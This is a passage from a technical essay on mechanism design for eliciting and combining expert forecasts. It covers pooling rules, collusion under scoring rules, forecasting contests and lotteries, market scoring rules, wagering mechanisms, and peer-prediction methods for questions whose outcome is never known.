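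This formula doesn't require any outcomes, because the covariance between an honest report and the truth equals the variance of the report. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies a related idea to AI models. It estimates the correlations between their answers to many questions without knowing the correct answers, and the resulting methods consistently beat majority voting.

When the outcomes of past questions are known, the principal can fit the weights to past scores. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for AI forecasters, choosing the weights that give the best Brier score on past questions and then testing them on new ones. The weights don't have to add up to one, so the data also determine how extreme the combined forecast is.

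She can also adjust the weights after every question. Neyman and Roughgarden show that this works well with the matching pool, because small steps towards weights that would have scored better can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. For scoring rules with bounded payments, they guarantee a limit on how far her average score falls below that of the best fixed weights, and this limit halves each time the number of questions quadruples. The logarithmic rule has unlimited penalties, so no such guarantee is possible for arbitrary forecasts, but *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves one for calibrated experts.

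Learning which expert is better can take a long time. Suppose one expert's signals are right 80% of the time and another's 70%, and both report honestly. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.05 on the one-dollar scale, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.30. It takes roughly 150 questions for the true difference to be twice the standard error of its estimate. Past scores also depend on what the experts were paid at the time. If the principal cuts the prize and an expert stops doing the research, that expert's old weight will be too high until enough new outcomes arrive.

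### When calibrated forecasts combine badly

The average of calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated. In the running example, events that one expert calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, but events that two experts both call 80% likely happen 94% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that linear pools of calibrated forecasts are generally uncalibrated.

Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example in which the pattern of reports is worth more than any single report. Two calibrated forecasters each say either one third or two thirds:

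| Part of the period | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The principal can work out the last column without seeing the weather. The second forecaster says two thirds only in the first part, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. The first forecaster says one third in the first two parts together, so it never rains in the middle part. Averaging the two reports would give one third in the middle part and one half in the others. Calibration usually narrows down the answer without determining it, and in those cases Guo and colleagues choose the action with the best guaranteed payoff. If the principal sees outcomes, she can keep a separate record of them for each combination of reports.

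Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, reports a much larger problem and attributes it to incentives. Wang simulated five agents forecasting an event with a base rate of 30%, where the agents' beliefs had a pairwise correlation of 0.5. A coordinator averaged their reports and raised an alarm if the average was above 30%. The coordinator missed 2.8% of the events when the agents reported their beliefs, and 20.3% when each agent gave what Wang calculates as the best report under the Brier score.

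The theory behind this result is flawed because it assumes that the true probability is the average of the five agents' beliefs. Suppose that when one agent believes 50%, the other four average 40%. The event then happens 42% of the time, so the first agent isn't calibrated and would correct an error by reporting 42%. Calibrated agents can satisfy the assumption only if they all hold the same belief. The corrected reports would also have to average 30%, the base rate, so they can't explain the average bias of −0.375 that Wang reports.

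Wang's tests on real data don't show the effect either. Five classifiers each saw 60% of the features in two datasets of network attacks and one of credit card fraud. Their beliefs were correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, and Wang argues that ordinary training on overlapping data is enough to cause the problem. But averaging their reports missed 1.0%, 4.3% and 16.1% of the positive cases in the three datasets, close to the 0.9%, 4.1% and 16.2% missed by Wang's preferred scheme, which rewards each agent's contribution to the group's accuracy.

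### Choosing a rule

The best choice depends mostly on what the principal knows about the prior and about shared evidence.

| What the principal knows | How to combine the reports |
|---|---|
| The prior, and that signals are independent given the outcome | Multiply the odds and divide out the extra copies of the prior |
| The prior and each expert's precision, for a quantity with independent errors | Use the precision formula |
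| The prior, but not how much evidence the experts share | Average, then push moderately away from the prior |
| Many past questions with outcomes | Fit the weights and let their sum vary |
| Many past reports, but no outcomes | Use the variances and covariances of the reports |
| Only two reports, from experts with independent signals | Guess the prior from their average |
| A large crowd whose members know the prior | Ask for predictions of others' answers |
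| Nothing beyond the reports, and she wants to beat a randomly chosen expert | Use the pool that matches the scoring rule |

When it is unclear how much the experts' evidence overlaps, an intermediate push limits the error. For two reports of 80% in the running example, the right answer is 80% if the experts saw the same evidence and 94% if their signals were independent. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 gives 89%, which is at most nine points off.

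## Contests, markets and other shared payments

The formulas for combining reports assume that each report reflects one expert's own evidence, but experts can make more money by coordinating their reports when the principal pays them separately. Suppose two experts put the chance of an event at 40% and 80%, and she pays each by the quadratic score on its one-dollar scale.

| Reports | Total pay if the event happens | Total pay if it does not |
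|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| 60% and 60% | $1.68 | $1.28 |

By both saying 60%, the experts gain eight cents whatever happens, and they can agree beforehand how to split it.

### Collusion under separate scores

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage. They prove that every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event allows it whenever the experts disagree. The colluders can guarantee a gain by all reporting the probability given by the pool that matches the scoring rule, because that report scores higher than the average of their separate scores whether or not the event happens. Under the quadratic score, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, so two experts who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two who believe 40% and 60%.

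Experts can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each user exactly what an honest report would have earned, and submits the same averaged forecast to the principal on behalf of every user. The portal's operator is guaranteed a profit without knowing anything about the event.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, explain how this collusion harms the principal. She can't see disagreement that might have led her to hire more experts. She also can't give more weight to the experts she trusts or keep a record of who was accurate. She can't work out the original beliefs either, because many different lies are profitable. If three experts believe 40%, 50% and 90%, any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7% guarantees them a gain. Collusion does the least harm when she pays by the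 quadratic score and wants only the plain average, which the colluders report anyway. If she instead multiplies the experts' odds, with a prior of 50%, collusion by the original pair gives her 69% instead of 73%.

With the prize for naming the right side, experts can't collude for a guaranteed gain, because an expert who switches sides gains a prize in one outcome and loses it in the other. But they can still collude in a cruder way, with one doing the $90 research and the other copying the answer. Each still expects to receive $240. The principal thinks she has two independent signals, so she announces 94% when the evidence supports only 80%. Any scheme that scores experts separately has this weakness.

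### Removing the guaranteed gain

With two experts, the principal can pay each one their own score minus the other's. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair has nothing to gain together. With three or more, two colluders could still gain at the expense of the others. Neyman and Roughgarden's solution for *m* experts is to pay each one

own score − (*m* − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + *α* × (probability that this average gave to what happened).

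An expert's own report affects only the first term, so honesty is still best for anyone acting alone. The multiplier (*m* − 1)² makes a coalition's total pay depend only on its average report, so its members gain nothing by all moving to that average. Because of the last term, any change in the average reduces the coalition's total pay in at least one outcome. This requires *α* to be negative or very large. The principal can leave out the last term if she accepts only reports strictly between 0% and 100%.

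With three experts the multiplier is 4, and adding $4 to every payment ensures that nobody ever owes money. If the event happens, experts who honestly report 40%, 50% and 90% receive $1.00, $1.24 and $2.20. If they all report 60% instead, they receive $1.48 each. The total is $4.44 in both cases.

This protection is expensive when experts can't lose money. With the $1,000 scale and three experts researching the yes/no event, each expects to be paid about $1,365, compared with $840 under separate quadratic scores. The multiplier also grows quickly with the number of experts, reaching 81 for ten, so most of the variation in an expert's pay soon comes from what the others say.

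The rule also prevents only certain gains, and Neyman and Roughgarden show that colluders can still raise their pay on average. In the three-expert version, experts who all believe the event has a 50% chance earn $1.75 each by saying so. The rule lowers each expert's pay when the others are accurate, so if they all report 100%, they each earn $1 if the event happens and $4 if it doesn't, or $2.50 on average. They need to trust each other, though, because any one of them can expect $2.75 by breaking the agreement and reporting 50%.

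In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) proposes dividing the experts into random pairs and paying each one the difference between their score and their partner's. Colluders can still profit under this scheme. With ten experts, the draw separates two colluders eight times in nine, and the experts who believe 40% and 80% then gain the full eight cents by both saying 60%. If the draw pairs them, they lose nothing. In the proof, Edwards checks only whether each colluder's own payment rises, and so overlooks the side payments that make collusion worthwhile. Edwards's other scheme, which arranges the experts in a random ring, has the same flaw.

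### Why a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration

Many organisations run contests instead of paying everyone. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to administer. But entrants in such a contest aim to beat each other rather than to maximise their expected scores.

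Suppose one entrant believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle, reasoned in a similar way. He modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

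*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with many questions, a clear leader can gain by understating their confidence rather than exaggerating it. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows whether each event's chance is 10% or 90%, while the others know nothing and say 50%. If the leader reports honestly, they beat the others as long as fewer than 30% of the events go the unlikely way. If they report 30% and 70% instead, they stay ahead until 40% do. With ten events and one opponent, this raises the leader's chance of winning from about 96% to 99%, but it leaves the principal with forecasts that are 20 percentage points off on every event.

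Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's reports. These conditions are harder to meet with many events, because the better forecaster's lead becomes too large.

### Honest lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest without randomness cannot make honest reporting strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but an expert can hold infinitely many different beliefs, so some false reports must do as well as honest ones.

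They therefore give each of the *n* entrants a chance of winning equal to

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where scores lie between 0 and 1. They call this rule ELF, for "event lotteries forecasting". The chances add up to one, and an entrant's own report affects them only through a proper score. If the entrants who believe 80% and 90% are honest, their chances are 48.5% and 51.5% if the event happens, and 58.5% and 41.5% if it doesn't. For several events, the principal averages the chances. Under mild conditions, no other honest contest between two forecasters on one event is better at picking the more accurate one.

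The lottery gives experts a weak incentive to work because winning depends heavily on luck. With three experts on the yes/no event, research raises an expert's quadratic score by 0.09 but the chance of winning by only three percentage points. The prize must therefore be $3,000, or $1,000 per expert, to cover an expert's $90 of research. Basing the lottery on who names the right side reduces this to $300 per expert, but experts then no longer reveal how confident they are.

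The principal can find the best forecaster by running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent and entrants believe they are, reporting honestly is still the best strategy, and the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. However, this takes many events. Suppose one expert gets a signal that is right 80% of the time and another always says 50%. After 100 events, the better expert wins the prize about 82% of the time. In an ordinary best-score contest, the better expert would win more than 99.9% of the time if both reported honestly.

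### Scoring against the best peers

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, try to reduce the role of luck without using a lottery. An expert who gives a 6% chance to an event whose true chance is 5% looks bad if it happens, although the forecast was excellent. WOMAC, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", compares each forecast with an estimate of the true chance instead of the outcome. To score one expert on one question, the organiser

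1. sets aside that expert and that question,
2. uses the outcomes of the other questions to find the most accurate peers,
3. averages those peers' forecasts for the question, and
4. deducts the squared difference between the expert's forecast and this average.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They scored forecasters on random sets of questions and checked the scores against 10 held-back questions. The WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on those 10 questions better than ordinary squared errors did, and averaging about the top 5% of peers worked best.

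The case for honest reporting is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores experts against the true probability, for example when signals are normally distributed and the prior is flat. They haven't proved it for WOMAC itself, and the yes/no event shows how honesty can fail. An expert with a "yes" signal believes 80%, but expects a peer with an independent signal to report 80% with probability 68% and 20% with probability 32%. The peer's average report is then 61%, so an expert who wants to be close to the peers should report that instead of 80%. This discourages experts from reporting the private evidence that makes their forecasts worth combining. WOMAC therefore looks better for ranking forecasters who don't react to it than for eliciting their beliefs.

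### Paying for improvements to a running forecast

In a *market scoring rule*, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, experts report one after another. The principal posts an opening forecast. Each expert may replace the current forecast and later receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The expert can't change the earlier forecast's score, so an expert who reports only once does best by stating their belief.

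When the payments are added up, every score cancels except the opening one and the last. The principal therefore pays only for the total improvement, however many experts take part. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) writes that groups cost "no more than individuals". If the principal multiplies the logarithmic score by a scale *b* and opens at 50%, she pays at most *b* ln 2, or about 0.693*b*.

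In the yes/no example, an expert who starts from 50% and moves the forecast to 80% or 20% expects to earn

*b* × [0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)] = 0.193*b*.

The next expert multiplies the current odds by the odds from their own signal, which moves the forecast to 94%, 50% or 6%. The expert's expected gain is 0.127*b*. To cover $90 of research for each expert, *b* must be about $711, so the principal's maximum subsidy is about $493.

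She pays $227 on average, because the opening expert now expects $137 for research that costs $90. Her total, including the cost of errors, is $580, compared with $570 if she hires one expert and sets *b* to $467. She can avoid overpaying by having both experts do the research before she draws their order at random. Each then expects 0.160*b*, so a *b* of $564 is enough, and she pays $180 on average. With three experts, a *b* of $656 achieves the first best, a total of $524.

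Setting a higher scale for the later expert would also reduce her payments, but two colluders could then make unlimited expected profit by posting an absurd forecast at the low scale and correcting it at the high one. Lowering the scale over time is safer. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests doing this once key information becomes public, since the principal then gets that information for free.

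Traders usually see the rule as a market in shares that pay $1 if the event happens. With *Y* "yes" shares and *N* "no" shares outstanding, the price of a "yes" share is

*e*^(*Y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*)).

As *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains, a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current round trades until the price equals their belief. Risk-averse traders stop sooner. If *b* is $711, moving the price from 50% to 80% means buying 986 shares for $652. The trader gains $334 if the event happens and loses the $652 if it doesn't, the same amounts the scoring rule gives.

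The next trader can lose even more, up to $870, so the scheme doesn't suit experts with limited liability.

A market like this works with one trader or many. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes it as a simple scoring rule when few people trade and an automated market maker when many do. The logarithmic version has a further advantage when questions are related. For example, a trader can bet on whether sales will reach a target if a product launches, and the bet won't change the market's probability of a launch. Hanson shows that only the logarithmic rule has this property.

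In a market, the experts combine the evidence themselves, which helps if they understand each other's signals better than the principal does. But a price is a single probability and may not show how much evidence is behind it. The next trader then can't tell how far to move it.

### When traders delay or mislead

Honesty is less certain when someone can trade more than once. Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. In the yes/no example with a *b* of $711, Alice expects $137 if she reveals her signal in her first trade, but only $90 if she waits until Bob has revealed his, because the two signals partly replace each other.

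She could also try to fool Bob by reporting 20% after a "yes" signal and correcting the price later. If Bob believes her, she loses $454 on average in the opening trade and earns back only $399 in the last one, so honesty is clearly better. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) cites the general result that truthful trading is an equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a stronger result for signals that are substitutes in a strong sense, meaning that each is worth less the more the market already knows. With such signals, traders reveal what they know at their first opportunity in every equilibrium.

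Signals that are more valuable together, called complements, have the opposite effect. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the event happens if the coins differ. The opening price is 48%. Alice believes 40% if she sees heads and 60% if she sees tails. Reporting either belief reveals her coin to Bob, who then knows the answer. She expects to earn about $14 if she trades immediately, but $479 if she waits for Bob to reveal his coin. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that for such complements, it is an equilibrium for Bob to reveal his information and for Alice to hold hers back until the last stage.

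Alice might do better still by lying. If she sees heads but reports 60%, and Bob trusts her, he becomes certain of the wrong answer and she makes a very large profit by correcting him. Bob should therefore not trust her, and the market forecast may incorporate little information until the end. According to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), Chen and others found in 2010 that bluffing can be profitable when signals are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as these coins are.

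Allowing each expert only one trade removes the reason to bluff, but experts may still earn too little to do the research. If Alice trades only once, before Bob, she earns $14 for her evidence, so she won't do research that costs $90, even though Bob's evidence is almost worthless without hers.

### Bets that finance themselves

A principal might hope to avoid paying at all by having the experts bet against each other. In the scheme of Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, each expert submits a probability and a stake. After the outcome, each one gains or loses

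stake × (own quadratic score − average score, weighted by stakes).

Suppose two people stake $100 each, and the first reports an 80% chance of an event while the second reports 50%. The first wins $10.50 from the second if the event happens and loses $19.50 to the second if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, the first gains $4.50 on average.

The gains and losses always add up to zero, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Each bettor earns more when their own forecast is more accurate and less when other people's forecasts are. The scheme treats all bettors alike, bettors gain nothing by splitting a bet between false names, and only relative stakes affect how the pool is divided. Lambert and colleagues prove that among smooth rules, this is essentially the only one with all these properties, so the principal can only shrink all the transfers by the same factor.

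Bettors do best to report honestly if their beliefs don't depend on what others do. If they would learn from each other's bets, their best reports can be slightly biased, because a prediction affects a bettor's payoff more when the total stake is large, and a large total may be a clue to the outcome. In an example with three bettors, someone who believes 50% reports 49%. The bias shrinks as more people take part.

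But these bets can't pay for research on their own. If two equally good experts each spend $90 on research and then bet against each other, they break even on the bet on average, so each ends up $90 poorer. An expert can recover the cost only from people who know less. In the yes/no example, someone who always says 50% would have to match the expert's stake of $2,000 and lose $90 on average. People may do this for fun, which is why Lambert and colleagues assume that bettors enjoy taking part, but someone who bets only for profit should not take this bet.

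The principal can provide the money by betting on her own prior forecast. If she and two experts each stake $3,000, and her forecast is 50%, each expert expects to win the $90 that the research costs. She loses $180 on average, and experts who know no more than she does can't expect to profit from her bet. Adding a fixed sum to the pool instead would also pay uninformed people to enter.

Collusion is still possible. Chun and Shachter show that in self-financed schemes the colluders' gain comes from bettors outside the coalition, and is largest when the coalition holds about half the stakes. If ten people stake $100 each, two whose probabilities for an event are 40% and 80% can collude to take a guaranteed $6.40 from the other eight. Collusion costs the principal nothing directly, but it may drive honest bettors away.

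### Paying for each expert's contribution

The principal can also combine the reports herself and pay each expert the difference between the joint forecast's score and the score of the forecast she would have made without that expert. Someone who copies another expert's report adds nothing useful, so they gain nothing by copying.

With two experts on the yes/no event, each one's report reduces the expected squared error from 0.160 to 0.118. Each expert therefore earns $90 on average if paid $2,125 times the difference in quadratic scores. As in the market, experts have to accept losses. An expert who moves the forecast from 80% to 94% owes $522 if the event doesn't happen.

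Under such a scheme, experts want the joint forecast to be as accurate as possible, because they can't affect the forecast made without them. If the principal combines the reports correctly, honesty achieves this. If she uses a plain average, experts will try to correct her mistake, so honesty isn't always best, contrary to Wang's claim. Suppose one expert gets a "yes" and expects the other to report honestly. The best report is then 99%, because the average of two honest reports would be too close to 50%. When both experts reason this way, they each report 94% after a "yes" and 6% after a "no". The average is then exactly right, although neither report is honest. A principal who wants a good joint forecast may not mind, but she can't use the reports to judge individual experts.

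The total cost depends on how the experts' evidence combines. If Alice's and Bob's coins were fair, neither coin would be useful alone, so each expert would receive credit for the whole improvement and the principal would pay for it twice. In a market, she would pay for it once, and all the money would go to whoever reported last.

Experts can greatly increase their pay under this scheme by colluding. Suppose two experts both get a "yes", and the principal multiplies their odds. If one reports odds of 1,600 to 1 and the other 1 to 100, the joint forecast is still the correct 94%. But the second report would have been very inaccurate on its own, so the first expert appears to have greatly improved the forecast. The pair's expected pay rises from about $85 to $1,850.

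### Comparing the schemes

The costs in the table are for two experts who each do $90 of research on the yes/no event. Except in the lottery, the experts are assumed to be risk neutral and able to pay deposits or bear losses.

| Scheme | Expected cost | Is honesty best for someone acting alone? | What can colluders gain? | Who combines the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quadratic scores | $180 | Yes | A certain gain whenever they disagree | Principal |
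| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule | $180 | Yes | With three or more experts, a gain on average but not for certain | Principal |
| Prize for the best score | Depends on the rivals | No | They can coordinate entries and share the prize | Principal, from distorted reports |
| ELF lottery with quadratic scores | $2,000 | Yes | A better chance of winning, at outsiders' expense | Principal |
| Market with random order | $180 | Yes, with one report each | A gain if outsiders report between them | Experts |
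| Self-financed bets | No research without a subsidy, $180 with one | Yes, apart from a small bias | A certain gain at outsiders' expense | Principal |
| Marginal contribution | $180 | Yes, if she combines the reports correctly | Potentially a very large gain | Principal |

If experts are unlikely to cooperate, separate payments are usually the simplest choice, and they leave the principal with a full set of reports to combine as she likes. A market is more attractive if the experts understand each other's evidence but she doesn't. A lottery makes sense mainly when she has to award a single prize.

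None of these schemes gets around limited liability in the yes/no example. Once the outcome is known, one expert's report gives no further information about another's signal, so making pay depend on it can't improve the test of whether someone did the research. An expert who can't lose money still costs at least $240, and the separate prize for naming the right side already achieves that minimum.

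## Paying experts when the outcome will not be known

Some questions never produce an outcome that the principal can use for payment. She may want to know whether a product would have succeeded if she had launched it, how good an essay is, or what a policy will do over fifty years. She can only compare an expert's report with other experts' reports, and peer prediction pays experts based on that comparison. It works because two people who have both studied a question agree more often than two people who haven't.

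### Paying for agreement

In the yes/no example, two experts who do the research and report honestly agree 68% of the time. An idle expert agrees with an honest one 50% of the time. Research therefore raises the chance of agreement by 18 percentage points, so the principal must offer a $500 prize for agreement to cover the $90 cost of research. She pays $340 on average, compared with $240 when she can see the outcome. The prize must be larger because the peer's report is only a noisy measure of the outcome.

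Scoring an expert against the majority answer of three honest peers lowers the prize to $379 and the average payment to $279, because that majority is right 89.6% of the time.

If experts can lose money, the noise doesn't raise the principal's costs. The principal can pay $250 for agreement and charge $250 for disagreement, so that an expert who does the research and reports honestly earns $90 on average, while one who does no research earns $0 on average. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds for almost any pattern of correlation between two experts' signals, provided the principal knows the pattern.

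But suppose all the experts say "yes" without doing any research. Each collects the $500 prize, and no expert can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this an *equilibrium*. Honest work is also an equilibrium, but it leaves each expert only $250 after the cost of the research.

Paying for agreement can also lead an honest expert to lie, even when acting alone. For the event with a 10% prior, research moves the forecast to 30% one time in five and to 5% otherwise. An expert whose forecast rises to 30% expects only a 29% chance that an independent peer saw the same signal, so the expert is more likely to match the peer by claiming to have seen the more common signal, the one that leads to a 5% forecast.

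### Scoring a prediction of the peer's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this second problem in 2005. Their method, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, set it out, has three steps:

1. The expert reports a signal.
2. The principal works out how likely a randomly chosen peer is to report each signal, given what the expert reported.
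3. She pays the expert by a proper scoring rule, treating this calculation as the expert's forecast of the peer's report.

The expert's report becomes a forecast of how likely the peer is to report the rarer signal. For the event with the 10% prior, that forecast is 29% if the expert reports the rarer signal and 18% if the expert reports the common one. If the peer is honest, the forecast is accurate only when the expert is honest too, so a strictly proper scoring rule gives the expert a higher expected payment for honesty than for lying.

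The choice of scoring rule again determines the cost. With the quadratic score, the principal would need a scale of $36,450 to cover $90 of research, because the two forecasts are so close. Paying a prize for agreement that is inversely proportional to how common the answer is, as in the *peer truth serum* of Faltings and others, costs less. The prizes are $4,050 for agreeing on the rarer signal and $1,012.50 for agreeing on the common one. The average payment is $900, about three times the $292.50 the principal would pay if she could see the outcome.

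The method needs only two experts and one question, but it requires her to know how likely each pair of signals is. Blind agreement is still an equilibrium, and it is now especially profitable because each expert collects $4,050 every time if everyone always reports the rarer signal.

Kong and colleagues show how to adjust the payments so that experts earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. Their result covers questions with two possible signals, one of which is more likely beforehand. In the running yes/no example, the two signals are equally likely, so no one can tell from the reports whether the experts are honest or have all swapped "yes" and "no".

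Some evidence suggests that the bad equilibria matter in practice. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gao and others in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than under peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, so it mattered little that a flat fee doesn't reward effort, and the experimenters didn't tell participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

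### The Bayesian truth serum

With Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004), the principal does not need to know how signals arise. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer, as in the "surprisingly popular" method of combining reports. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. Experts also earn a score for predicting accurately.

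Suppose a large crowd does the research in the yes/no example and the event is going to happen. Then 80% of the crowd says "yes", while the average predicted share is 58.5%. Experts who say "yes" each earn ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.31, and those who say "no" each earn −0.62. An expert with a "yes" signal, who thinks the event is 80% likely, expects to earn 0.13 from reporting it and −0.43 from lying. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so everyone earns zero.

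So blind agreement no longer pays better than honesty before the cost of research is counted, but that cost matters too. If the principal gives the prediction score very little weight, a scale of $321 stops one expert from guessing while the others work. At that scale, honest experts earn only $41 on average for $90 of research, and they would all be better off agreeing blindly. The scale must reach $712 for honest work to be as profitable as blind agreement.

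The other drawback is that the guarantees require the number of people answering each question to grow without limit, according to *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013). A later version works with small groups, but experts can earn the maximum possible payment under it by blindly agreeing. The experts must also share a prior, though the principal needn't know it.

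### Subtracting agreement on unrelated questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh instead use several questions of the same kind. The principal pays an expert for agreeing with a peer on a question they both answered, minus the agreement she would expect between their answers to different questions. In the simplest version, she pays the expert $500 if the two answers to the shared question match, and charges the expert $500 if the expert's answer to a second question matches the peer's answer to a third.

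| What the experts do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both research and report honestly | 68% | 50% | $90 |
| One researches, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both research and swap "yes" and "no" | 68% | 50% | $90 |

Always saying "yes" now earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than full effort and honest reporting, even if experts have different abilities or use different strategies on different questions. Experts who all swap "yes" and "no" earn the same as they would by reporting honestly, so they have no reason to prefer swapping.

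The method needs two experts and three questions between them. The principal doesn't need to know how accurate the experts are, only that they do better than chance when they work and that the questions have two possible answers, neither certain beforehand. Payments can be as low as −$500. If she can't charge the experts and instead adds $500 to every payment, a single answer costs her $590 on average.

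Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trusted person answers each question honestly and better than chance. Nobody needs to know who that person is, but the prize must be larger when their participation is less likely. If everyone else is answering blindly and a trusted person is the peer 10% of the time, the prize must be $5,000 to make $90 of research worthwhile.

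### More than two answers

Subtracting chance agreement can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two graders judge essays as poor, good or excellent, and their honest grades occur together this often:

| | Peer says poor | Peer says good | Peer says excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader says poor | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Grader says good | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Grader says excellent | 5% | 14% | 11% |

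Honest graders agree 52% of the time on the same essay and 34% of the time on different essays, a difference of 18 points. If both say "good" whenever they mean "excellent", they agree 80% and 52% of the time, a difference of 28 points, so they earn more by not distinguishing excellent essays from good ones.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) presents the *correlated agreement* mechanism, in which the principal treats two answers as a match if they occur together on the same question more often than they would by chance. Here "good" and "excellent" occur together 14% of the time, compared with 9% by chance, so she rewards the pair, and honest graders now earn the full 28 points.

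Under this rule, no strategy can pay more than honesty, and answering without looking pays strictly less. Shnayder and colleagues call this *informed truthfulness*. Some other strategies can pay just as much as honesty, though. In the example, graders who merge "good" and "excellent" still earn 28 points, so the principal can't count on learning the difference between the two. The problem arises in practice, since peer grades on a large online course platform didn't meet the condition under which the simpler subtraction works.

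Two experts and three questions are enough, and the principal needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated. If she doesn't know this, she can estimate it from the experts' reports on many questions, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

### Kong's determinant mechanism

The mechanism in Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, needs no prior knowledge and only a few questions, twice as many as there are possible answers. For yes/no questions, it works as follows:

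1. Two experts answer the same four questions.
2. The principal divides the questions into two pairs.
3. For each pair, she counts how often both experts said "yes", both said "no", or they disagreed in either direction.
4. She multiplies the count of "both yes" by the count of "both no", and subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement. This is the determinant of the table of counts.
5. She multiplies the two determinants together and pays in proportion to the result.

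Distorting answers in the same way on every question multiplies the average determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For example, an expert who reverses a random tenth of their answers multiplies each determinant by 0.8 on average, and the average payment by 0.64. Honesty therefore earns at least as much on average as any other strategy, whatever the peer does, as long as each expert treats all the questions alike. If the peer answers blindly, every strategy earns zero on average.

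With only four questions, though, the payments are very uneven. In the running example, each determinant averages 0.18 when both experts are honest, so their product averages 0.0324. Covering $360 of research on four questions therefore requires a multiplier of about $11,100. An honest expert receives that sum 5.6% of the time, owes it 2.4% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing. I would use many more questions than the minimum. Kong also assumes that experts already have their signals, and notes that no such payment can motivate an expert to work when the peers do no work.

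The table summarizes what each method needs. The guarantees don't account for the cost of the experts' research, so the principal still has to scale the payments high enough to cover it.

| Method | What the principal must know | Minimum size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | How likely each pair of signals is | Two experts, one question | Honesty is an equilibrium, but blind agreement may pay more |
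| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing, if the experts share a prior | A very large crowd, one question | No equilibrium earns more for its answers than honesty |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Experts who work beat chance on yes/no questions | Two experts, three questions | No equilibrium pays more than honest work |
| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of answers go together | Two experts, three questions | Nothing pays more than honesty, and blind answers pay less |
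| Determinant mechanism | Nothing | Two experts, twice as many questions as possible answers | Honesty is best whatever the peer does, if each treats all questions alike |

### Reaching the first best with known costs

For an unknown quantity, the principal can score each expert against an estimate made from everyone else's data. The mechanism of Cai and colleagues pays

*c* − *d* × (own figure − estimate from the others' data)².

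If the experts' errors are independent, the expected squared difference is the variance of the expert's own error plus the variance of the others' estimate. The expert can change only the first part, so the incentive to work is the same as if the principal could see the truth, and it doesn't depend on how hard the others work. The principal sets *d* so that the expert stops at the effort she wants, and *c* so that the average payment equals the cost of that effort.

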